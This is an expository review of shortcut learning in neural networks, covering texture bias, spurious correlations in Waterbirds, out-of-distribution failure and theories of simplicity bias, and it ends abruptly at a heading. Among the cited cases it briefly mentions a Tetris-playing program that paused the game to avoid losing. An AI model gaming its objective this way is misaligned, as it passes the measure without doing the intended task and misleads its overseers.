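# Shortcut learning as a common cause of texture bias, spurious correlations and poor out-of-distribution generalization

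## Three failures of neural networks and the claim that they share a cause

Shortcut learning is a common kind of failure in neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs match the answers people have supplied. Sometimes the tuned function gets those answers by a rule that nobody intended. Such a rule is a *shortcut* if it works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change in ways the network should be able to handle. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures researchers had studied under separate names are symptoms of this one problem. Other researchers have since traced this problem to a preference for simple functions.

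### One example of each failure

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made a picture with the outline of a tabby cat and the skin of an elephant, and ran it through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The top answer was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, followed by indri (a lemur) and black swan. For the ordinary photograph of the cat, the same classifier's top answer was tabby, at 71.1%. *Texture bias* is a classifier's tendency to follow surface pattern over object shape when the two disagree.

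The language example is BERT, a language model from Google. BERT had to pick the statement that connects a given reason to a given claim, and its best run scored 77%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then trained it on the candidate statements alone, without the claim or reason, and it still reached 71%. Single words carried much of the signal, and the presence of "not" was enough to beat chance. A *dataset artifact* is a regularity that comes from how a dataset was made and gives away the label.

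In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled a photograph of cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A few photographs prove little, and Beery and colleagues offer them as anecdotes before making a proper measurement.

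### How training settles on a rule

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out a probability for each class. To train it, engineers choose a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy: for each example the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. It is close to zero when p is close to one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the average loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way:

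θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, L is the average loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the commonly used version, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step and takes many thousands of steps.

The training loss depends only on outputs and labels, so any property of the input that helps predict the label can lower it. Such a property is called a *feature*. The *core feature* is the one meant to decide the label, such as the animal in an animal picture; some papers call it the invariant, stable or robust feature. When grass appears with cows in nearly every training photograph, relying on grass lowers the loss too. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that if a bird's shape and the blue of the sky predict the label equally well, the photographs don't determine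 whether the intended task is to classify birds or backgrounds.

Developers usually test a trained network on a random part of their data that they held back from training. Because the split is random, the training and test data come from the same distribution, so this is called an *in-distribution* test (many papers write "i.i.d."). It detects a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that identifies cows by the grass around them, because cows appear with grass in the test set too. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test uses data from a different distribution, such as pictures of cows on beaches.

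Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal moves past, at ten places in the American Southwest. They then tested it on images from other days at the same places and from nine new places. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones, with a similar mix of species at both. When they repeated the test on images cropped to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new places was still more than double the rate at the familiar ones. Cropping removes most of the scenery, so background alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. Lighting and camera type also differ from place to place.

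### Spurious correlations and the Waterbirds dataset

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if it comes from chance or from a third variable that drives both, rather than from one causing the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon governs both, so a forecaster could use one to predict the other even though neither affects the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply this causal definition. In their survey of the literature, Bell and Wang found that researchers judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, generalises to unseen data, resembles what a person would use, or does harm.

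For shortcuts, it is useful to define a *spurious correlation* in terms of generalisation, as a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Elephant skin is an excellent sign of an elephant in almost any real photograph, so by this standard a texture rule goes wrong only on unusual images, such as a cat in elephant skin. If the standard were human-likeness instead, the rule would be wrong even when it labels images correctly.

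The standard example of a spurious correlation is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other birds are labeled "landbird". The background is either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

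A rule that used only the background would therefore be right 95% of the time on data with the training proportions, but always wrong on the two rare groups. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence scored 97.3% on average, weighted to the training proportions, and 60.0% on its worst group, so it did not rely on the background alone. It had come close to doing so after one pass through the training data, when it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. Longer training raised accuracy on the rare groups to 100% on the training images, but the worst group reached only 60% on new images, so part of that fit must have been memorisation.

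The bird predicts the label better than the background does, so predictive power cannot explain why the background dominated early on. Something else must have made the background easier to use, but whether it was "simpler" is disputed. The network had also been pretrained on other photographs, which may explain the background's advantage as much as any general preference does.

The Waterbirds dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) attributes some oddly low worst-group scores to that error. Waterbirds is still the usual illustration of shortcuts, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use it to introduce them in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*.

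The three failures differ in kind. Texture bias is a property of a trained network, a spurious correlation is a property of data, and poor OOD generalization is a test result. They can also occur together, as with the cow on the beach, where a correlation between cows and grass plausibly produced the bad result. A common cause would have to explain why networks learn certain features from the data and why doing so later lowers their accuracy.

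### The classification of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues begin with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the object's position instead of its shape.

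They then sort all possible decision rules into nested classes. The widest class contains every rule, including useless ones. The next contains the rules that solve the training data, and the one inside that contains the rules that also solve an in-distribution test. The innermost contains the intended solution, which also holds up on OOD tests. A shortcut is a rule that solves the training data and the in-distribution test but fails on OOD tests.

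| Kind of rule | Training data | In-distribution test | OOD test | Star-and-moon example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails | "star" whenever a white pixel is present |
| Overfitted | works | fails | fails | a lookup list of the training pictures |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | position, or the number of white pixels |
| Intended | works | works | works | shape |

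The scheme fits the toy experiment exactly because position always predicts the label there. It fits Waterbirds less neatly because a pure background rule gets 5% of the training images wrong, so strictly it does not solve the training data. A network that does solve them combines the background with other features and memorised exceptions. Most real shortcuts are probably mixed in this way. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that the innermost class depends on people's expectations, and they write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

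Geirhos and colleagues use this classification to support the claim that many of deep learning's failures can be seen as "different symptoms of the same ...". The preprint opens with a comparison to Newton's law of gravitation, which in 1687 explained tides, planetary orbits and falling objects, phenomena that had until then looked largely independent. They think deep learning is at an earlier stage of a similar unification. The journal version, published in November 2020, opens without this comparison but keeps the claim.

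Their cases include a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. A Tetris-playing program paused the game to avoid losing. Rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour were using the smell of the paint.

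The comparison with Newton makes the 2020 account sound stronger than it is. We can calculate a tide from the law of gravitation, but nobody can calculate from the 2020 account how strongly a network will follow texture, given how strongly it follows backgrounds. The account is still useful as a common description: in each case the learner passed the test without acquiring the ability that the test was meant to measure. This description supports practical advice, above all to make OOD tests routine. But it says little about mechanism, because it also covers rats, which do not learn by gradient descent on cross-entropy. Whatever rats have in common with BERT must be more general than any detail of how people train networks.

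### What the 2020 account blames

According to Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut requires an unintended feature in the data that predicts the label, and a learner that bases its rule on that feature. They argue that four components together determine which solutions are easy to learn, and they do not single out simplicity as the cause.

Architecture matters because it makes some features harder to use than others. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, which makes location hard to exploit. By their account, such a network could not have taken the shortcut in the star-and-moon experiment. Changing the training data can block a particular shortcut, such as texture. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, but a modified loss can force it to use all the available information. In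 optimisation, stochastic gradient descent favours simple functions, but the learning rate also matters, since large steps lead to simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make complex patterns and memorisation easier.

Simplicity is thus one influence among several, appearing under both the loss and optimisation. The conclusion sounds more sweeping when it says that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". But easy is not the same as simple. The position rule for stars and moons is the same rule for every network, yet it was easy for the network in the experiment and, according to Geirhos and colleagues, out of reach for a convolutional one. The sentence also risks being empty unless someone can say in advance which solution is easiest, since whatever a network learned would count as the easiest. Geirhos and colleagues seem aware of this,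 as they list finding out what makes a solution easy among the tasks still to be done.

The 2020 definition makes shortcuts rules that fail on OOD tests, and it is usually this failure that reveals them. The claim that shortcuts cause poor OOD generalization is therefore partly true by definition, unlike the claim that texture bias and reliance on cue words have the same cause. Teney and colleagues even call shortcut learning "synonymous with poor OOD generalization", but a network can fail on OOD tests without using a shortcut. For example, a network that relied on exactly the right feature could still fail on a photograph too dark to show it. Some researchers also use a different definition. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes cues that lower accuracy on in-distribution tests, which the 2020 definition would exclude. To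 test the link between shortcuts and OOD failure empirically, researchers have to identify the feature a network relies on without using the drop in accuracy, and then measure how much of the drop that feature explains.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made the stronger claim two months after the preprint, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They proposed that *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions, is "a unifying contributing factor" behind poor OOD performance and other major failures. By simple functions they meant those whose decision boundary has few linear pieces. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later treated simplicity bias and shortcut learning as the same thing, and Şirin and colleagues write without qualification that the bias towards simple functions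 "results in shortcut learning".

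## What would distinguish one mechanism from one name

The claim that texture bias, spurious correlations and poor OOD generalization share a cause can mean at least four things: that one name covers all three, that they arise in the same kind of situation, that they come from the same preference in the learner, or that they come from the same process inside the network. Papers often don't distinguish between these. In one paragraph of background, *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes three separate claims that each need their own evidence: shortcut learning is the use of surface regularities, it comes from a bias towards simple functions, and models with equal training performance can behave differently in use.

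### Four readings of the claim

On the weakest reading, "shortcut learning" is a *shared name* for any rule that passes in-distribution tests and fails out-of-distribution ones. This reading predicts nothing, because the name would apply to both a texture-biased image classifier and a language model that relies on cue words even if they had nothing else in common. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Some define it by high accuracy on in-distribution data, others by how easily small adversarial changes to the input break it, and these definitions can pick out different features.

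On the *shared situation* reading, the data fit several rules and the learner ends up with one that later fails. Geirhos and colleagues write that "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently", which is true for nearly any learner, including a statistically optimal one. Suppose a bird's visible shape gives the right label 90% of the time, the background does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds favour the background by 19 to 9. A classifier that maximises accuracy will therefore follow the background, and fail when the backgrounds change. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes this as one of two existing models of why classifiers use spurious features, the other being simplicity bias.

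When several rules fit the training data equally well, that fact alone does not determine which one a network will learn. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on drawings in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. All three kinds relied mainly on colour, with little variation over ten random starts, whereas a learner with no preference should have used different cues on different runs.

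That regularity suggests a *shared preference*: given several usable cues, networks favour the simpler one. Since even an optimal classifier relies on a shortcut to some extent, the preference has to explain only the excess. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, define it that way:

shortcut bias = reliance of the trained network − reliance of the optimal classifier

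They then trained networks on Waterbirds images, holding the bird's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) at 0.99 while varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell steeply on images where bird and background conflicted. An optimal classifier would have been far less sensitive to this change, so the training data alone do not explain the drop.

The most specific reading of "common cause" is a shared process, such as the same stage of training or the same component of the network. Two systems could rely on simple cues for different reasons, one because it learns them first and then stops, the other because most settings of its weights express simple rules. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) found that simpler features in a ResNet-50 tend to skip the main sequence of layers through residual connections,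 which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. These connections are a candidate for the shared component. BERT has them too, so one could check whether information about cue words takes the same route.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared name | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shared situation | Any learner can fail, and failures shrink as the data rule out the shortcut | Failures that persist when the data leave only one rule open |
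| Shared preference | An independent measure of simplicity forecasts which cue a network will use, in images and in text | Networks that regularly use the harder of two equally predictive cues |
| Shared process | Changing one stage or component moves all three failures | A change that moves one failure by that route and leaves the others alone |

### The circularity problem

A shared preference for simplicity explains something only if researchers can measure simplicity independently of which features networks use. If they call texture simpler because a network used it, the reasoning is circular and any result would confirm the theory. The claim that networks always learn the easiest solution has the same problem.

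Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied on the Waterbirds background more than its predictivity warranted, and concluded that the background must be more *available*, meaning easier for the network to extract. Availability inferred only from this reliance cannot explain it. But they also changed the images directly by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, or taking away the background's colour. Each change should make the background less available, and each raised accuracy on images where the bird and background conflict. These results are evidence for the explanation because they could predict the direction of each result before seeing it.

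Shah and colleagues avoid the circularity by building features whose simplicity they fix in advance, measured by the number of linear pieces. This works for artificial data, but nobody can count the linear pieces of "texture" in a photograph. Morwani and colleagues add that even the notion of a feature "lacks a rigorous definition", which is why experimenters rely on datasets with the features built in.

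A third approach is to measure the network before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fed images to untrained networks and fitted linear classifiers to recover colour, shape and texture from the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties both predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was still easier to recover than shape, and shape easier than texture.

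This result supports the forecast but complicates the common-cause claim. Shape ranked ahead of texture, whereas classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, rely more on texture than on shape. So texture is not inherently simple. How easy it is to learn may depend on how the images render it, so explaining texture bias by simplicity requires measuring that ease on the photographs in question.

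### A worked example: colour against digit shape

Marty and colleagues predict which cue a network will use and the amount of training data at which it will switch to another. The network's task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than five. The digit's shape is the core feature, and its colour is a spurious feature that often agrees with the label.

They begin by measuring how hard each cue is to learn alone. To isolate colour, they shuffle every other property across the images so that only colour still predicts the label. They train fresh networks on larger and larger amounts of this data, and test each on the next batch of unseen examples. The loss starts high and falls to a floor. Adding up the excess above the floor gives the cost of learning the cue:

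L(cue) ≈ Σᵢ (loss on example i, after training on the examples before it − final loss)

With base-2 logarithms, the total loss is in bits and estimates the rule's *description length*, the number of bits needed to state it. The total is small when a network needs few examples to learn a cue.

The next quantity is H, the average loss per image that remains once the network has learned the cue. If colour disagrees with the label on some images, no amount of training on colour will remove that loss. For N training images, the total cost of relying on a cue is L + N × H, and the forecast is that the network will rely on the cue with the lower total. The two totals are equal at

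N* = (L_shape − L_colour) / (H_colour − H_shape)

Suppose, for example, that colour takes 50 bits to learn and agrees with the label 90% of the time, leaving about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per image, while shape takes 1,050 bits to learn and determines the label completely. With 500 images, the total is 285 bits for colour and 1,050 for shape, so the network should use colour. With 5,000 images, the total for colour rises to 2,400 bits while shape stays at 1,050, so the network should use shape. The switch comes at about 2,100 images.

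Finally, Marty and colleagues trained networks on images containing the competing cues. To see which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. They repeated this while varying how noisy or complex the cues were, and the points at which networks switched from one cue to the other correlated with the predicted points at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually rather than sharply, as the theory predicts they should.

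Speed of learning helps predict which cue a network will use when final accuracy on each cue alone does not. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network trained on symbols alone reached 100% accuracy and one trained on patterns alone reached 99%, so the two cues looked about equal by that measure. But a network trained on both cues together scored 96% on patterns and 33% on symbols, no better on symbols than a network trained only on patterns.

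The forecast is limited because L depends on both the cue and the learner, so a different architecture or a pretrained network could give a different ranking. The method also does not explain why colour is quick to learn. And the simplicity preference it supports depends on the amount of data. In a second version of the task, Marty and colleagues added small watermarks that were highly predictive but hard to learn, because the network had to memorise many patterns. The simplicity preference delayed this shortcut, but with enough data, networks switched from digit shape to the watermarks, which would fail in a new environment.

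### Tests across tasks and models

One successful forecast on coloured digits is little evidence about BERT. The shared-preference reading requires the same measure to work in both vision and language, and description length is a reasonable candidate. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) notes that this measure does not depend on the domain and could apply to images as well as text.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied language models that had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Each of their 20 datasets paired a real rule, such as a verb agreeing with its subject, with a surface cue, such as a singular noun just before the verb. They measured the description length of both, then added sentences that had the cue but broke the rule, until the model followed the rule. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue,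 the fewer of these counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the relationship is causal.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same tendency when they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels. Across three of their tasks, the share of counterexamples GPT-2 needed rose from 1% to 50% as the intended feature became harder to extract. The workshop study was small, but it suggests the pattern does not depend on cross-entropy.

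A measure of this kind has worked on both digits and sentences. That is better evidence for a shared preference than separate anecdotes, although these experiments do not put ImageNet textures and cue words on one scale. The measure is also hard to use in some settings. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) says that it is not straightforward to extend the measure to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) warns that a model may be able to extract a linguistic feature but not tend to use it.

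There are other ways to measure availability, and they may disagree. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could memorise each cue. Colour took 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. Their ResNet-20 favoured the cues in the same order. But when they measured how far they could disturb a trained network's weights before retraining led it to a different cue, shape came ahead of scale. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) computes availability from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. If a researcher tries several measures and reports only the one that fits the results, the explanation becomes circular again.

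A stronger test is to change the preference and measure which failures change with it. *Neural Redshift* (2024) does this on a small scale, using images of digits beside a band of colour. A two-layer network learned the colour more easily when its weights were scaled down, and the digit more easily at an intermediate scale. The decisive test would make such a change in large image and language models and check whether texture bias, reliance on spurious cues and OOD losses all shrink. Adding pretraining data would be a poor way to make the change, because it could improve all three for unrelated reasons.

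The same difficulty affects comparisons across many existing models. If the three failures share a cause that varies from model to model, models with more texture bias should also rely more on backgrounds and lose more accuracy on new data. But this pattern could also appear because some models are better trained than others, so the comparison has to hold general ability fixed. A lack of correlation would also be hard to interpret, because the shared cause might be about equally strong in all the models.

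The last test is to look for one failure without the others. Nagarajan and colleagues show that even a single failure can have separate mechanisms by isolating two ways training can make a model rely on a spurious feature, in tasks where that feature has no simplicity advantage. The watermark experiment also produces a shortcut without a simple cue. These cases refute the claim that a preference for simplicity causes every failure, but not the weaker claim by Shah and colleagues that it contributes.

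### Shared causes that explain little

The texture-biased classifier, the BERT model that relied on "not", and the Waterbirds network all learned by gradient descent. In a sense it caused all three failures, since none of them would have learned anything without it. But the networks that succeeded also learned by gradient descent, and a cause present in every case cannot explain why one network fails where another succeeds, or why a network uses colour instead of shape.

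Taken together, the four components that Geirhos and colleagues list have a similar weakness, because they cover nearly everything that goes into a trained network, so any failure would fit. The list becomes informative when someone varies one component and predicts the effect. Marty and colleagues' formula makes this possible. Making the colour noisier should bring the switch to shape forward by a calculable amount, and the observed switch did come earlier.

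"Gradient descent prefers simple functions" could also pass this test. One would train the same architecture by another method and see whether the bias toward simple functions disappears. It might not, because Scimeca and colleagues argue that rules based on simple cues occupy far more of the space of possible weights than rules based on complex ones. If so, many training methods would arrive at the simple rules, and gradient descent would be common to all three failures without causing the bias toward simple cues.

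## Theories that networks learn simple functions first

Theorists have argued that a network can end up with a simple rule because gradient descent learns simple rules before complex ones, or because most settings of the weights express simple rules whatever the training method. Most of them wanted to explain why large networks generalise at all, and the application to shortcuts came later. They define "simple" differently, so a result about one kind of simplicity may not hold for another.

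### Spectral bias

Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of sine waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly and carry the function's broad trend, while high-frequency waves carry its local wiggles. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained networks to reproduce such sums and found that they learned the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones. They called this tendency *spectral bias*.

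Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 points between 0 and 1. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Every 100 training steps, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained, and found that it learned the slower waves first. The order was the same when they made the fastest wave ten times as large as the slowest, so that learning it would remove far more of the error. They used all the training points at every step, so the randomness of small batches can't explain the order.

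Measuring every wave would take too much computation for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, so the researchers instead added a wave to the labels as noise. A slow wave hurt the network's performance on held-out digits, but a fast wave lowered its best score only slightly, because the network had learned the digits before it began to fit the noise. With further training it fitted the noise too, and its error on held-out digits rose.

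The neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another, gives a formula for this order. For n training examples the kernel is an n-by-n table, K. In an extremely wide network this table hardly changes during training. If the loss is the squared error, the errors on the training examples then follow

rate of change of the errors = −η K × errors

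where η is the learning rate. For certain patterns of error across the examples, multiplying by K changes only their size. These patterns are the eigenvectors of K (eigenfunctions, when the inputs form a continuum), and the factor λ by which K rescales each one is its eigenvalue. The error in each pattern, or mode, shrinks independently of the others:

error in mode i after time t = exp(−η × λᵢ × t) × starting error in mode i

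Suppose the learning rate η multiplied by the training time t has reached 5. A mode with eigenvalue 1 then has exp(−5), or 0.7%, of its initial error left. A mode with eigenvalue 0.01 has exp(−0.05), or 95%, left and would need a hundred times as much training to reach 0.7%. When the inputs are evenly spread, slowly varying patterns typically have the large eigenvalues, so the formula reproduces spectral bias. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias as faster decay of the error along low-frequency eigenfunctions.

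Rahaman and colleagues explained the order differently. They proved that the size of a ReLU network's weights limits how strongly it can express high frequencies. Gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually, so the network learns high frequencies later. In their experiments, the weights did grow as the high frequencies appeared.

They also found that whether a function counts as slowly varying depends on how the data lie in the input space. They placed the training points on a flower-shaped curve and trained the network to fit waves running along it. The network learned fast waves more easily when the flower had more petals, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can still vary quickly along a winding curve. The same rule may therefore be easier or harder to learn depending on how the data are arranged.

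The formula doesn't fully explain shortcuts, because every mode with a positive eigenvalue eventually converges. A difference in speed therefore produces a lasting shortcut only if training stops early or if learning the fast mode affects the slow one. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once the network has fitted the examples that agree with the shortcut, they contribute little to the gradient and the exceptions have more influence, which would work against the shortcut. This would fit the Waterbirds network's improvement on its rare groups during training, but not the errors that remained at the end.

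### Two meanings of frequency

In spectral bias, frequency means how fast the learned function's output changes as its input changes. *Frequency Principle* (2019) calls this *response frequency* and distinguishes it from *image frequency*, which is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A blank grey image has an image frequency of zero, and a sharp edge adds high image frequencies.

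Two invented tasks show that the frequency of detail in an image can differ from the response frequency of the rule that labels it. In the first, every image is a plain grey card, and the label flips with each small step in brightness. The images contain no detail, but the rule has a high response frequency because a tiny change in the input reverses the label. In the second, each card has fine stripes in a fixed position, and the label depends on whether their contrast is above some level. The stripes are high-frequency detail, but a single filter can measure their contrast, and an output that rises steadily with contrast has a low response frequency.

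Spectral bias does not by itself predict texture bias. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) notes that sharp textures contribute to the high frequencies of an image, but this does not determine whether a rule based on texture has a high or a low response frequency.

The confusion is easy to make because researchers have also reported a low-to-high order for image frequency. If that order decided what networks rely on, they should favour coarse outlines over fine texture, but Geirhos and colleagues found the opposite in ImageNet classifiers. Şirin and colleagues do find that networks in texture-driven domains use a few low image frequencies even though the high ones predict better. That finding concerns images and doesn't follow from the sine-wave experiments.

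### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* uses the neural tangent kernel to analyze shortcuts and suggests why they persist after training. It defines a feature as an eigenfunction of the kernel and works out which features have the largest eigenvalues when the data contain a shortcut.

The theory covers linear networks, which have no activation functions, and data that fall into clusters. One cluster might be waterbirds on water and another waterbirds on land. In the easiest case to calculate, each cluster's centre lies in a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. Let π be the share of the examples in a cluster, m the distance of its centre from the origin, and s the average variance within clusters. For the feature pointing towards that cluster,

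eigenvalue = s + π m²

influence on the trained network = π m / (s + π m²)

Suppose a common cluster holds 47.5% of the examples and a rare one 2.5%, with m = 1 and s = 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the common cluster's feature 4.6 times as fast. The imbalance remains at the end of training, when the influences are 0.83 and 0.20. With much tighter clusters (s = 0.001), the final influences are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. In experiments with a two-layer ReLU network on points in a plane, the boundary between the classes likewise tilted towards the larger clusters only when the clusters were spread out.

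These results don't require the shortcut to be simpler than other features in the usual sense. Every feature in the theory is a linear function of the input, so all are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, which counts linear pieces. Training favors the shortcut because so many examples share it.

To test the idea on ordinary networks, the paper defines the availability of a labelling g of the examples as its alignment with the top eigenvectors of the kernel:

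availability = Σᵢ (λᵢ / √Σⱼλⱼ²) × (overlap of g with eigenvector i)²

On coloured digits, the shortcut labelling was more available than the correct one by 0.098 ± 0.013. For a pretrained ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds with cross-entropy, the difference was only 0.015 ± 0.045. It was clearer under squared error, at 0.018 ± 0.008. The shortcut labelling for Waterbirds also came from the network's test predictions. It marks an image as positive only if it shows a waterbird on water, so it depends partly on the correct label.

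When the shortcut was a patch in the corner of the image, measured availability rose with the size of the patch, as it should. But it also rose with the correlation between shortcut and label, so the measure mixes availability with predictivity, which Hermann and colleagues had kept separate. A high value may mean that the cue is easy to extract, or only that it agrees with the label in most of the training examples.

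The measure also depends heavily on the network and the data. When the task was to tell dogs from cats, and most of the cats were dark, the more available labelling for an untrained ResNet-18 was partly based on colour. For one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the correct labelling was more available. Early learning speed gave the wrong prediction for a network without pretraining on Waterbirds images with the birds shrunk by 40%. The network at first learned the background labelling more slowly than the correct one, but its final predictions matched the background labelling better.

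### Simple functions fill more of the space of weights

The other explanation is based on which functions a network computes when its weights are picked at random, not on the order in which it learns them. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a small ReLU network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible input combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In ten billion random draws of the weights, some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. They estimated that the functions' probabilities ranged over 39 orders of magnitude.

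The frequent functions were simple in the sense of being compressible. If one writes a function's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones, a standard compression algorithm can shorten the string when it contains repeated patterns. The theory behind the experiment puts a ceiling on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K(f) + b)

K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The constants a and b depend on the kind of network but not on the function. If a is 1, a function whose description is 20 bits shorter has an upper bound on its probability about a million times higher. The formula describes only the form a bias would take, so the evidence that networks have this bias comes from the sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network applied to 1,000 small photographs,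 using another measure of complexity.

The argument concerns weights drawn at random, but networks are trained by gradient descent. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent samples roughly evenly from the weights that fit the training data. This assumption has some support. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) cite a comparison across many datasets and architectures in which gradient descent and random sampling found the same functions to a first approximation. They obtained a similar match on seven-input functions.

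The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), explains why the bias toward simple functions has to be so strong. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible functions, so a learner with only a mild preference for simple ones will still usually learn a complex one. In ordinary networks, the probability of each function falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows, so the two effects cancel.

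Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the bias. They used networks with tanh units, whose S-shaped response makes the bias depend on how widely the starting weights vary. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes on them, which left 2⁶⁴ functions it could have learned. Networks with a narrow range of starting weights did well on simple targets. Those with a range eight times as wide did much worse, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. Networks with either range did badly on very complex targets.

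The function that the strongly biased networks found most often was typically simpler than the target. This bears directly on shortcuts because it shows that a network can fit every training example and still learn a rule that is too simple, as in the star-and-moon experiment. However, Mingard and colleagues tested on unseen inputs from the same small set, not under changed conditions.

Scimeca and colleagues apply the argument to cues. They report that rules based on preferred cues fill more of the weight space and that the loss is flatter around those solutions, so small changes to the weights increase it less. They also trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and age. But these cues together didn't account for the networks' accuracy on matching test images, so the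 networks were probably also using a cue that the researchers hadn't labelled.

The formula is good evidence that networks are biased against arbitrary rules, but it doesn't determine which of two reasonable rules a network will learn. Most of the 39 orders of magnitude separate orderly functions from near-random ones, and a rule for birds and a rule for backgrounds are both orderly. The formula also gives only an upper bound.

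### Optimiser or architecture

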